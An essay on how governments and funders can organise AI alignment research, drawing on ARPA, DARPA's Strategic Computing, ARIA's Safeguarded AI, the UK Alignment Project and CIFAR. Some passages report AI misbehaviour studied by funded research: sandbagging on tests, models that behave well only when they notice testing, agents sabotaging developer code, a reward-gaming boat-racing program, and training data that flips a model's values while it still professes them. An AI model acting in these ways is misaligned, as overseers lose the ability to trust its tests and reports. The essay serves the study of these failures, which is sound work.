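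The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi spent years opposing this view and gave his fullest answer in "The Republic of Science" (1962). He compared scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. They finish fastest when everyone watches the others and adds a piece whenever they see where it fits. A director who handed out tasks would only slow them down, because no director knows what each helper can see. Polanyi also thought that nobody could foresee the practical uses of discoveries. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on BBC radio about technical uses for Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of one, though the first atomic bomb exploded that July.

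The best reply to Polanyi is that scientists finish the parts of the puzzle that interest them. Their careers depend on prestige and on making discoveries first, and the most prestigious problem may not be the one the public most needs solved. Wartime governments also directed research on radar and the atomic bomb with great success. Polanyi could answer that those projects applied physics that scientists had already discovered through free inquiry.

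Soviet biology is the most damaging evidence against Bernal. The state backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and effectively banned the subject in 1948. Bernal defended Lysenko in print. A planner with enough power can impose an error on a whole field, and the people who could correct it lose their jobs. A grant-making institute has nothing like that power, since academics can ignore its research agenda and apply elsewhere, but the danger grows if one funder dominates a small field.

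Polanyi's account is difficult to apply to alignment. His puzzle solvers coordinate because each can judge the work of the people nearby. That requires shared standards, which alignment, a young field spread across economics, mathematics and machine learning, has barely begun to develop. UK AISI made a similar argument on the Alignment Forum, saying that the most useful project depends on what everyone else is doing, which is hard to see. People therefore drift toward problems that are elegant or easy to test and neglect others. The institute thought the known problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists. As a funder recruiting theorists, it has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its long lists of problems make the claim believable.

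A possible deadline strengthens Bernal's side. If AI systems far more capable than people arrive within a few years, a field that grows at the usual academic pace will be too late. But a deadline also makes a wrong plan more harmful, because there may be no time to try another. Nobody yet knows whether alignment mainly requires applying existing science, as radar did, or new fundamental ideas, as physics did before relativity.

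An institute has reason to steer researchers toward neglected questions, but not to steer them all toward one solution. It also has reason to favor questions whose answers will be useful even if the plan behind them fails. One reader of UK AISI's post did not expect debate to work but still welcomed the agenda, because solving many of its subproblems would be useful under other approaches.

### Signs of a bad agenda

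The easiest way for an agenda to fail is by attracting relabelled work, and Myers's results help explain why. Researchers apply when a call resembles what they already do, so an agenda close to existing fields attracts more applicants, including many who will add the word "alignment" to a project they were going to do anyway. UK AISI's Challenge Fund, a separate scheme for AI security and safety, asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", but every applicant will promise that. A better check is to compare the proposal with the applicant's recent papers, because a plan that differs only in its introduction is probably work they would have done anyway. Funders can also ask which gap in a safety argument the result would fill.

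Another bad sign is a topic that companies would fund anyway, such as making chatbots follow instructions. Academics don't need to work on problems that larger models and more computing power will solve by themselves. UK AISI guards against this in one of its entries by asking for a benchmark that measures how well AI systems give research advice, along with evidence that scores on it do not simply rise with the industry's ordinary progress.

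Some important questions can't be tested outside an AI company. Universities have no access to a developer's internal code, for example, so they can't test directly whether an AI agent could sabotage it. An institute can sometimes provide a substitute before it publishes the question. UK AISI built environments that closely imitate developers' internal systems and released a preview, called ControlArena, for anyone to use. Where today's models are too weak to carry out a proposed method of oversight, UK AISI suggests using human volunteers instead, which a psychology department can arrange. If the institute can offer neither a substitute nor access, the question belongs with its own staff, who may be able to examine the real system.

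## Programme managers who choose the people and the problems

A programme manager is an official with a budget and the authority to choose projects largely on personal judgement. The best-known examples worked at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the US Defense Department founded in 1958 and renamed DARPA in 1972. J. C. R. Licklider opened ARPA's computing office in 1962, and over the next decade it paid for much of the early work on interactive computing, graphics and networks. Britain now has an agency on the same model, ARIA, which runs a programme on AI safety.

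### A small office with a large budget

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes an office with a director, a few programme managers, an administrator and one or two secretaries. Outside firms and other parts of the Defense Department handled the contracts. A proposal could get funding within weeks, sometimes days.

The managers did not use peer review. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a manager with a good idea usually had to persuade only two people, the head of the office and the head of ARPA. The office spent $15 million in 1965, far more than older funders of computing such as the Office of Naval Research. It preferred teams to individuals and often committed money for several years at a time.

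Licklider arrived at ARPA with a plan. His 1960 paper, "Man-Computer Symbiosis", had argued that people and computers should work together in real time. Most users at the time handed in a job and came back later for the answer. ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, was busy with missile defense and left him alone. Licklider also chose his successor, Ivan Sutherland, and the office kept roughly the same vision under four directors in the 1960s.

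Researchers had even more freedom than the managers. Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon University, recalled telling ARPA only "in sort of general terms" what his group would do with the agency's money. But ARPA brought its researchers together every year to present results and argue about them. These meetings let the managers compare projects and gave the researchers an audience that understood the work. ARPA held separate meetings for graduate students.

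### Project MAC, from proposal to product

Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was one of the office's largest awards. Its main aim was to improve time-sharing, in which one computer switches among many users so quickly that each seems to have the machine to themselves.

Sharing a large computer gave each user more computing power for the same money. A mainframe's power then rose roughly with the square of its price, so a machine that cost twice as much was about four times as powerful. If 30 people pooled the price of 30 small computers, they could buy one about 900 times as powerful as each small one. With all 30 working at once, each would still have about 30 times the power of a separate machine, minus the power used to switch between users.

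Licklider helped Robert Fano, a former MIT colleague, develop the proposal, and then seems to have reviewed it himself, without outside advice, before sending it to Ruina for approval. ARPA justified the project to the military as research on command and control, though Licklider's aims were much broader. Work began in 1963, and MIT had received $25 million by 1970. That averages out to between a fifth and a quarter of the whole office's 1965 spending each year.

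The team started with a time-sharing system that MIT's Computation Center had already designed under a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of university science. In 1964 it served 24 terminals across the campus. A year later MIT began a more ambitious system, Multics, with General Electric and Bell Laboratories. IBM, MIT's usual supplier, had lost the work because it refused to modify its machines. Multics eventually supported 1,000 terminals, 300 of them at once, but it took so long that Bell Laboratories pulled out in 1969. Two Bell researchers, frustrated by Multics's complexity, then wrote a much simpler system called Unix, which became one of the project's most lasting results.

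By 1967, 20 firms were competing to sell time-shared computing in a market worth $20 million, and by the mid-1970s almost every new mainframe offered it. ARPA's effect on this growth is hard to determine. Three organizations, including MIT, had built time-sharing systems before Project MAC, so the idea would probably have spread anyway. The National Research Council credits the project with convincing IBM and other manufacturers that they had to offer time-sharing. If that is right, the $25 million did more to spread the technology quickly and widely than to invent it.

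Graphics is perhaps a better case for the office. Douglas Engelbart's group at the Stanford Research Institute used money from ARPA and NASA to build the first system with a mouse and windows, which it demonstrated in 1968. ARPA also supported Alan Kay's doctoral work at the University of Utah on a computer that one person could own. Kay later joined Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, where Robert Taylor, a former head of the ARPA office, was hiring. Xerox built Engelbart's and Kay's ideas into the Alto, which inspired the Apple Macintosh. The office's work on networks produced the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

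### Why it worked, and how far to trust the story

The managers were clearly good. Most were researchers on leave for about two years, so they knew which groups could do the work and had opinions about where the field should go. But the National Research Council warns against crediting management technique and emphasizes how little they interfered. They also came at a good time, because engineers had made computers fairly reliable in the 1950s and the obvious next question was what to do with them besides arithmetic.

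Long-term funding also mattered because students could count on support until they finished their doctorates, which is difficult to promise with a one-year grant. ARPA rarely helped those students continue the same research at other universities, so many took the methods they had learned into companies and civilian work. This helped the country, though ARPA may not have intended it.

The military could also buy what the research produced. In a later example, DARPA supported the design of a powerful desktop computer at Stanford University, and the computer's developers founded Sun Microsystems in 1982. DARPA then gave universities money to buy such machines, and those purchases made up 80% of Sun's sales in its first year. A state AI safety institute has no comparable power. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and they can ignore an alignment method even if a professor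 has proved it sound. An institute would therefore need to find out early what evidence a developer would need before using the method.

The usual account of ARPA leaves out most of its failures. The National Research Council chose programmes for its history because they had been influential, while Roland and Shiman say that most of the office's risky projects failed and that a small share made up for the rest. Much of the testimony comes from people who gave out the money or built their careers on it. In Computerworld's *Happy birthday, Sputnik! (Thanks for the Internet)*, for instance, Leonard Kleinrock, who had a key role in the ARPANET, praises managers who let researchers "run with research as they saw fit". Without a count of the failures, nobody can tell whether these managers chose better than a panel of reviewers would have or just had more money at the right moment.

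Most of ARPA's money went to a few universities, chiefly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, because powerful computers were too expensive to spread around the country and ARPA wanted groups large enough to make real progress. This hurt universities that never got the chance to become good, and ideas that were unfashionable at the favored ones. Other funders limited the damage. The Office of Naval Research gave small contracts to promising people, whom ARPA could then fund on a larger scale, and NSF had committed $66 million to university computing centers by 1970. Alignment research has fewer public funders to support work that one programme manager overlooks.

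The personal ties between ARPA's managers and the researchers they funded would alarm a modern auditor. After leaving ARPA in 1964, Licklider worked at IBM and then returned to MIT to direct Project MAC, which he had approved. Sutherland funded a new program at Utah, later joined it, and then helped found a company to sell the research. Roland and Shiman found surprisingly little criticism of this. They think the men wanted to shape their field more than to get rich, and that a tiny field cannot avoid such connections. That seems fair to the individuals, but it doesn't help a researcher with a good idea who knew nobody at ARPA.

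### Strategic Computing and the pull of the demonstration

By the early 1980s DARPA was focusing more on applications, partly because Congress had pressed for military relevance. In 1983 it began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years pursuing machine intelligence. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman to write a history of the initiative, then withdrew its support before they had finished. They never got full access to the files, but they interviewed many of the people involved and had no reason to flatter the agency.

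Two officials shaped the plan and disagreed about how research works. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to improve chips, computer designs and AI software together and see what became possible. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, had to sell the plan to Congress and the armed services, so he wanted to promise each service a machine. The final plan included both approaches. Managers had to start designing the machines before researchers had made the breakthroughs they required.

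The Army's machine was a driverless vehicle, meant to cross 50 kilometers of open country at up to 60 kilometers an hour on a reconnaissance mission. DARPA hired an aerospace company, Martin Marietta, to build it, and paid universities under a separate programme to develop the vision software. Martin was supposed to test the universities' software on the vehicle and adopt whatever worked, while also showing progress in public demonstrations on fixed dates.

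DARPA then added a demonstration in May 1985, six months before the first scheduled one. The vehicle followed a road for 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace, and DARPA said it was 100 times as fast as any earlier autonomous vehicle. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) counts the project as the next major advance in autonomous outdoor driving.

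Progress was much harder after that. Shadows, dirt on the road and the low autumn sun confused the vehicle, and software that worked one day could fail the next. One road-following program assumed that the ground was flat, while another handled hills but not curves. With the next demonstration always a few months away, Martin's engineers chose cautious technology and concentrated on passing. One subcontractor's obstacle-avoidance program worked only on roads, so the company could not even test it in a parking lot.

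University researchers were supposed to share Martin's vehicle as a test bed, but they could hardly get time on it. Martin's computers did not run the academics' usual operating system and had no connection to the ARPANET. Carnegie Mellon therefore proposed converting Chevrolet vans, at less than $1.2 million for two, but budget cuts left it with one. The researcher Chuck Thorpe said the van had "onboard power, onboard computers, onboard sensors, and onboard graduate students". In early tests it moved at ten centimeters a second. It was not going to impress Congress, but researchers could try risky ideas on it and fail without an audience. DARPA eventually cancelled Martin's vehicle, while Carnegie Mellon's line of vehicles was still in use when the history was published in 2002.

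Other parts of the initiative did better, as the outcomes that Roland and Shiman report make clear.

| Part | Aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Army vehicle | Cross-country reconnaissance without a driver | Cancelled |
| Air Force pilot's associate | A computer assistant for flying and tactics | Cancelled after producing some useful components |
| Navy battle management | Software to help plan and assess fleet operations | Two systems in regular use by the late 1980s |
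| Speech recognition | Understanding spoken commands | Met or exceeded its goals; 94% accuracy on 1,000 words by 1989 |
| Expert systems | One general tool for reasoning from stored rules | No general tool, but useful planning software |
| Computer vision | Reliable understanding of a scene | No method that worked consistently |

A program for planning military transport, added later, helped the Army move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990. Its supporters say it justified everything the initiative spent on AI. The initiative also brought computers with many processors working in parallel into practical use, although the best-known manufacturer of these machines, Thinking Machines, went bankrupt. *Computer technology*, John Alic's 2003 review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that 90% of the company's machines went to federal agencies or defense contractors.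 Alic also thought it misleading to call the initiative a failure, because military technology can take 15 or 20 years to reach the field.

Nobody produced machine intelligence, and DARPA quietly turned the remaining effort toward faster computers. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts in ten years to impose a management scheme. One director cut the money for AI and the next restored it. Roland and Shiman conclude that Kahn was more realistic than Cooper, because applications succeeded only where the underlying research happened to be ready.

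DARPA had recently done better with a looser plan. Its programme on advanced chips, begun in 1978, specified the area but let university groups propose most of the work. It supported chip designs at Berkeley and Stanford that companies quickly adopted, and it paid for the workstation that became Sun's first product. This fits the argument that an agenda should identify the gap and leave the method to researchers.

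Alignment research is especially vulnerable to the demonstration problem. If a grant depends on showing a minister a well-behaved model every six months, the grant holder will learn to produce good demonstrations, much as OpenAI's boat-racing program learned to collect points instead of finishing the race. A better milestone would be one that a negative result can also meet, such as finding the conditions under which an oversight method fails.

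### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is the closest current counterpart to Licklider's office. It is separate from UK AISI. Each programme director writes a thesis about what might be possible and then spends a budget trying to prove it. Directors typically serve three years, with a possible two more, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive, previously ran a programme at DARPA.

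David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, wrote the original thesis for Safeguarded AI, which ARIA published in early 2024. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as power grids under a mathematical guarantee of safety. He hoped governments might then agree that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks the guarantee first.

The guarantee would work roughly as follows. Experts and AI systems write a mathematical model of the grid, including what is uncertain about it. They then write a specification, for example that the AI must not raise the chance of a blackout above some limit. An AI system designs a controller and supplies a certificate, a mathematical object showing that the controller meets the specification in that model. A small, trusted program checks the certificate, so nobody has to trust the AI that produced it.

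This is practical only if checking a certificate is much easier than finding one, as it is for some kinds. An old example is the Lyapunov function, a quantity that always falls as a system runs, much as a ball rolling around a bowl loses energy until it settles at the bottom. Finding such a function for a complicated controller may take an enormous search. Once somebody has a candidate, a checker only has to confirm that it always falls, which proves that the system will settle.

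However, the proof covers only the model, and the real grid may behave differently. If the modelers forgot that two power lines cross the same flood plain, a flood could knock out both lines even though the certificate is valid. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and that people will need good tools for auditing them.

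The first design had three technical areas: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA began with a £3.5 million call for work on the tools (ARIA, 2024). ARIA's *Funded projects* now gives the whole budget as £59 million and lists more than 15 teams working on theory alone. Most are at universities, including Oxford, York, Edinburgh and Pisa, and a few are independent researchers. ARIA marks some of these projects as closed without saying why, so they may have finished.

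In November 2025 ARIA dropped the machine-learning area, shortly before the deadline for teams applying to train specialized AI for the programme. Dalrymple had come to expect that ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the necessary skills, and he thought it more likely than not that he would choose no team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalls saying so to a colleague, Nora Ammann, and to ARIA's chief technology officer, who replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive at the time approved the decision on a call.

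ARIA moved £18 million, about 30% of the budget, from machine learning to the mathematical tools. In April 2026 it announced that Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, had taken over as director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* notes that Dalrymple stayed on as technical advisor. Ammann's second reason for the change is that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now has two areas, tools and applications, and its applications begin with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

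Dalrymple's forecast about AI progress looks right. Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model rebuilt a 16,000-line piece of scientific software, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. A conventional funder would probably have finished the competition and paid the winners, only for commercial models to overtake them. There is also good evidence for the new direction. About a decade ago, DARPA showed that software with a mathematical proof of correctness could withstand sustained attack, even on a helicopter. The proofs took too much human labor to use widely, but AI could remove much of that labor.

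The speed also hurt teams that had spent weeks on their applications, who lost the chance to compete because of a conversation they were not part of. The new direction is also further from alignment. Verified software would make it harder for a misused or misbehaving AI to break into a power station, but it does not make the AI do what its developers intend. Ammann acknowledges that the programme's success still depends partly on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are. UK AISI therefore cannot assume that ARIA will cover the alignment questions that UK AISI leaves out.

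### Staff, pay and authority

An institute that wanted to work this way could start with two or three programme managers who have done research in the area and can read a proof or rerun an experiment without help. They should disagree about what makes alignment hard. In a field without settled standards, one manager with a theory can give a group of researchers a shared direction, but if the theory is wrong, every project will share its error. Each manager would need a contracts officer and some technical support, because ARPA could work with so few managers only when other people did the paperwork.

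Pay is a bigger problem for a state institute today than it was for Licklider's office. His managers came for the influence and could usually return to a university, whereas a good alignment researcher can now earn far more at an AI company. Still, paying a programme manager well costs little compared with funding a bad portfolio. If three managers each distribute £10 million a year, paying each of them £100,000 above the normal government rate adds 1% to the cost. Where the rules forbid that, the institute can borrow academics for two or three years, with a guarantee that they can return to their university posts.

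A ministry is most likely to balk at giving programme managers the authority they need. Managers need to be able to approach a researcher who has not applied, approve a multi-year award with one or two signatures, and stop a project that isn't working. They also need budgets large enough to support teams. Even the largest of the Alignment Project's first grants would pay for only a small group, not for anything like Project MAC. Ministers can set the budget and the broad purpose, but if they also approve individual projects, the manager becomes an adviser and the institute can no longer act quickly.

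In return, managers should have to explain their choices. George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, made his staff answer six questions about every proposal, including what was new about the idea and how they would measure progress and success. Roland and Shiman report that he applied the questions harshly, and the researchers resented the pressure for quick applications. But a page of written answers is a small burden for a large award, and a later reviewer could compare the answers with the results.

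The institute should not copy ARPA's casual attitude to conflicts of interest. A manager who wants to fund a former colleague or a likely future employer should hand the decision to someone else, and the institute should publish its reason for any award it makes without competition. Alignment is a small field, so a manager who knows it well will often have to hand over decisions.

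## Open calls judged by experts

The main alternative to trusting a programme manager is an open call, in which anyone eligible can propose a project and a group of experts chooses among the proposals. After the Second World War, the US Navy showed that a government body with a practical mission could let academics pick their own topics. American politicians argued for five years about the harder question of who should judge the proposals.

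### The Navy pays for basic research

Congress created the Office of Naval Research (ONR) in August 1946. Wartime money for university laboratories was running out and no civilian agency existed to replace it, but the Navy had funds and the legal power to sign research contracts. ONR's officials asked academics what they wanted to study, and funded pure mathematics and low-temperature physics with no foreseeable naval use. By a commonly quoted estimate, ONR accounted for about 40% of the country's basic research spending in the late 1940s. That spending included research outside universities, so ONR's share of university research may have been different.

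The Navy became a patron of science without planning to. According to Harvey Sapolsky's *Science and the Navy* (1990), ONR's first leader, Admiral Harold Bowen, wanted the office to develop nuclear propulsion. Another part of the Navy got that job, leaving ONR with a research budget and few superiors who cared how it spent the money. That changed after the Korean War began in 1950, when the Navy wanted more research it could use. An institute that hopes to copy ONR's openness should therefore get a written guarantee of it.

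ONR is better evidence for open topics than for expert panels, because its own scientific officers made the funding decisions, usually after asking outside scientists for advice. In practice, their role was somewhere between Licklider's and that of a modern review committee.

### Bush, Kilgore and the National Science Foundation

Vannevar Bush, who had directed much of America's wartime research, proposed a civilian foundation in *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945). He wanted a part-time board of mostly scientists to run it and choose its director. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia had been working on a rival plan since 1942. Kilgore wanted the president to appoint the director, the money to reach more of the country, and the public to own patents from publicly funded research.

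In 1947, Congress passed a bill close to Bush's. President Truman vetoed it because it would have given control of public money to people who were "essentially private citizens". Under a compromise reached in 1950, the president appoints the director and board of the National Science Foundation, but scientists' opinions weigh heavily in choosing grants. The foundation's first director, Alan Waterman, had been ONR's chief scientist. He started with only $3.5 million for the first full year.

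Truman's objection still applies to any panel whose members also depend on grants, and Bush's fear that politicians would pick the science applies to any ministry that makes the final decision. The British and Canadian institutes have resolved these problems in different ways.

### How the Alignment Project chose

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened the Alignment Project's first round on 30 July 2025 and closed it six weeks later. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* from UK AISI describes two stages. Applicants first sent a problem statement of up to 500 words, plus up to 500 words on deliverables and 200 on the budget. Reviewers judged these on five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" (whether the work would produce something others could use) and the team's ability to deliver. A proposal had to pass all five, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment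 Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

Each shortlisted applicant then had about four weeks to write a full proposal with the help of a research sponsor, an expert assigned by UK AISI. The sponsor could suggest changes to the method, scope and budget. A separate panel assessed the finished proposals. UK AISI kept sponsors off it to prevent "advocacy bias", because people tend to favor proposals they helped write. Each member of the funding coalition, which includes AI companies, could also score proposals by its own criteria before a selection board decided.

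The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7.5%. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* also reports 60 awards, spread across only eight countries.

Dividing £27 million by 60 projects gives a mean award of roughly £450,000. In February 2026 the government described the £27 million as "available" and expected a second round that summer, but UK AISI now says that more than £27 million went to more than 60 projects in the first round. Some of the total may also be computing credits rather than cash. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* said the original offer included up to £5 million in credits from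 Amazon. If the £27 million includes all of those credits, the mean cash award falls to about £370,000.

The Alignment Project's first £15 million, roughly $20 million, was a lot of money for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. When one round is this large, any bias in how it selects projects also skews what the field studies.

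### Where the real cut came

The independent panel is the most reassuring part of the design, but it reviewed only 101 proposals. The research sponsors reviewed the short first-stage applications, and about 87% of applicants went no further. UK AISI planned to announce the shortlist a week after the deadline, which would have left reviewers a week to read nearly a million words if every applicant used the full word allowance.

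Short applications save researchers a great deal of time. Danielle Herbert and colleagues (2013), in *On the Time Spent Preparing Grant Proposals*, surveyed applicants to Australia's main medical research funder and found that a proposal took an average of 34 working days. At that rate, 800 full proposals to the Alignment Project would have taken nearly 120 years of work, more than nine-tenths of it on proposals that failed. But a newcomer with an unfamiliar idea has only 500 words to explain it, and UK AISI gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback.

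Its earlier Systemic Safety Grants, for protecting services such as hospitals and power grids from AI risks, followed almost the opposite order. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, two parts of UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, ran the review. Outside reviewers first narrowed the pool of applications, an expert panel assessed the rest, and UK AISI made the final selection.

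| | Systemic Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | More than 300 | More than 800 |
| First cut | More than 150 outside reviewers | Research sponsors |
| Shortlisted | 82 (about 27%) | 101 (about 13%) |
| Next assessment | Expert panel | Panel independent of the sponsors |
| Final choice | UK AISI | Selection board |
| Awards | 20 (under 7% of applicants) | 60 (about 7.5%) |
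| Usual maximum | £200,000 | £1 million |

Outsiders probably widened the range of projects funded by the Systemic Safety Grants. The 20 projects include training for union members on AI risks, a study of AI in judicial decisions, and work by a philosopher and a roboticist on how machines should handle hard choices. But UK AISI could still drop any project the panel liked. It influenced the Alignment Project early, through the sponsors, which outsiders are less likely to notice. An institute that wants both expertise and independence could have an outside reviewer and a member of staff each read every short application, and let either of them put it through.

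The Challenge Fund was designed to make decisions quickly. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* reported a total of £5 million, enough for at least 25 grants at the £200,000 maximum, and a promised decision within 12 weeks. UK AISI accepted applications on a rolling basis from March 2025 and planned two to four weeks for shortlisting, about two weeks with a sponsor, and up to four weeks for the decision. The fund closed that August, according to a notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site. Rolling applications let researchers start while a question is still current, but they make proposals harder to compare because reviewers must judge early ones before seeing later ones.

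The Alignment Project planned to move about as fast, making its last decision ten weeks after the deadline. UK AISI announced the awards in February 2026, three months after the planned date of that decision, although some winners may have heard earlier.

### Terms that suit some researchers better than others

The Alignment Project pays grants monthly in arrears, after the grant holder reports on agreed milestones. A group spending £450,000 over 18 months would have to cover £25,000 a month before being reimbursed. A large university can do that easily, but a small nonprofit may not be able to. UK AISI allows one payment in advance in exceptional cases, and making this routine for small organizations would be sensible. Under the guidance, whether a negative result can meet a milestone depends on the individual grant agreement.

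Projects are also short. UK AISI generally recommended 6 to 24 months, but only 4 to 6 months for projects it funds directly. A grant can pay a doctoral student for work on the project but, unlike ARPA's long-term funding, is not meant to cover a whole doctorate. Funding ends if the lead researcher moves to another university.

### What the grants have bought so far

Two papers from September 2026 give an early idea of the results. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) tested a popular approach to making models behave well in situations their training never covered. In this approach, called midtraining, developers train a model on a large amount of text about the principles it should follow before it learns to act as an assistant. The Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) supported the study.

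The researchers invented a world in which a model chooses ships for trading voyages. They gave one version of the model text about a charter of rules for choosing fairly, then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice, so the right motive could not be inferred from the examples alone. In later tests where the two conflicted, this version followed the charter 90% of the time.

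Then they repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) changed so that profit took priority. The model now followed the charter 13% of the time, despite midtraining on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. In conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

Midtraining also did not make models reliably follow rules that the later examples left out. In the largest model, it raised compliance with those rules from 19% to only 53%. The setting is artificial, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may use better methods than they have published. Even so, research like this is a good use of public money, because a company that relies on midtraining has little reason to publish such a result.

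The second paper, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), is theoretical. It studies what a developer can achieve with rules and rewards when she doesn't fully know an AI system's preferences or what it can do. Like the UK AISI problem described earlier, it draws on Carroll's model of unknown actions. One of its examples is sandbagging, in which a system deliberately does badly on a test to look less capable. The deception works only in this direction, because a weak system cannot fake a pass.

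In the model, the best action is some number *θ*, but the system would choose *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. If the system takes that action, the developer loses *b*², so she loses 4 when the bias is 2 and 16 when it is 4. She tests the system before deciding which actions to permit.

If more capable systems are less biased, the developer can give wider permissions to systems that pass harder tests. A capable system then has no reason to fail on purpose, and the developer does as well as if she had known its abilities and bias from the start. If more capable systems are more biased, she would want to restrict the ones that pass. Those systems would then fail on purpose, so testing doesn't help her, and she can do no better than offer every system the same permissions.

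This is a useful warning for institutes that mainly test models, because it shows that the value of a test can depend on how the developer will use the result. The paper calls itself preliminary and its setting oversimplified, and it is not yet known which of the two cases describes real systems. The paper also differs from the project UK AISI announced, a study of how AI systems adapt to users over time and how designers might control what those systems remember. Papers on those topics may still come, but the grant evidently left the economists free to pursue another good problem.

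ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) describes a two-year grant that pays five researchers to study how models detect that they are being tested. The team has promised to release its tools and data openly. This project is harder to judge than some others, but it looks well chosen, since a model that behaves well only when it notices a test can pass most of the tests an institute runs and still behave badly outside them.

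Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford University are working on an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Theirs is designed to settle on solutions with known probabilities, which might let developers steer training away from undesirable ones. A closely related paper, *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026), came out in January, before the award announcement, and lists other funders, so it should not count as a result of the grant. It also raises the question of additionality, or how much of the research would have happened anyway. The grant may mainly pay for testing the method at a larger scale, which is still worthwhile if nobody else would fund it.

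LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, received a grant for an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The award raises a question about conflicts of interest because Bengio is also one of the funding project's expert advisers, who, according to UK AISI, guide its "direction and research focus". The published selection process gives advisers no vote on individual grants, and UK AISI said it would consider conflicts from the first stage. Excluding every adviser's organization would rule out some of the strongest groups in a small field. But UK AISI should publish how it handled cases like this one, because outsiders otherwise cannot check whether it was fair.

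### Canada's arm's-length funder

Canada is funding CIFAR with C$27 million under a single agreement from November 2024 to March 2029, according to a record from the industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The ministry expects broad results, such as useful knowledge for policymakers and more skilled researchers who stay in Canada. CIFAR is an arm's-length funder, meaning it spends government money but makes its own scientific choices.

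*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the programme awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in its first year, an average of C$200,000 each. The programme covers algorithmic bias, disinformation and the risks of companion chatbots, as well as loss of human control over AI. UK AISI has ruled out a focus on bias, so a British researcher who wants to study it would have to seek funding elsewhere. This difference may be due as much to the two governments' priorities as to CIFAR's independence. Still, a minister can redirect an institute's own grants more easily than those of a charity with a signed agreement to 2029.

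CIFAR has awarded the money slowly. The first year's awards used about 9% of the total, and CIFAR announced roughly C$2 million more in early 2026. To use the rest by March 2029, it would have to spend more than C$7 million a year from then on, though some of that will go on administration and other activities. Starting slowly can be better than funding weak proposals, but a four-year programme has limited time to find stronger ones.

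CIFAR has also used the UK's Alignment Project to fund research, supporting four Canadian projects with C$165,000 each for one year and a possible second (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). In one, Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, will work on estimating the chance of failures so rare that ordinary tests never find them.

If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent test, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester would therefore need about three million tests without a failure. Other fields have statistical tools for estimating rare events with far fewer trials, and Jiang plans to adapt them. An open call ought to attract this kind of proposal, because the relevant knowledge already exists in another discipline.

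### Longer awards to people

Every scheme described so far funds projects. The main alternative is to fund promising scientists and let them choose their own research. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso tested this approach in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011) by studying the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder that supports biomedical scientists in this way. Its awards then lasted five years, HHMI usually renewed them at least once, and scientists who lost one had time to wind down their laboratories. Scientists with ordinary NIH project grants faced shorter review cycles and had to set out their plans in advance.

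The economists compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but not an HHMI post. They gave more weight to comparison scientists whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI group, and measured how each group's output changed. HHMI scientists published about 39% more papers than expected and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also had more flops, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks.

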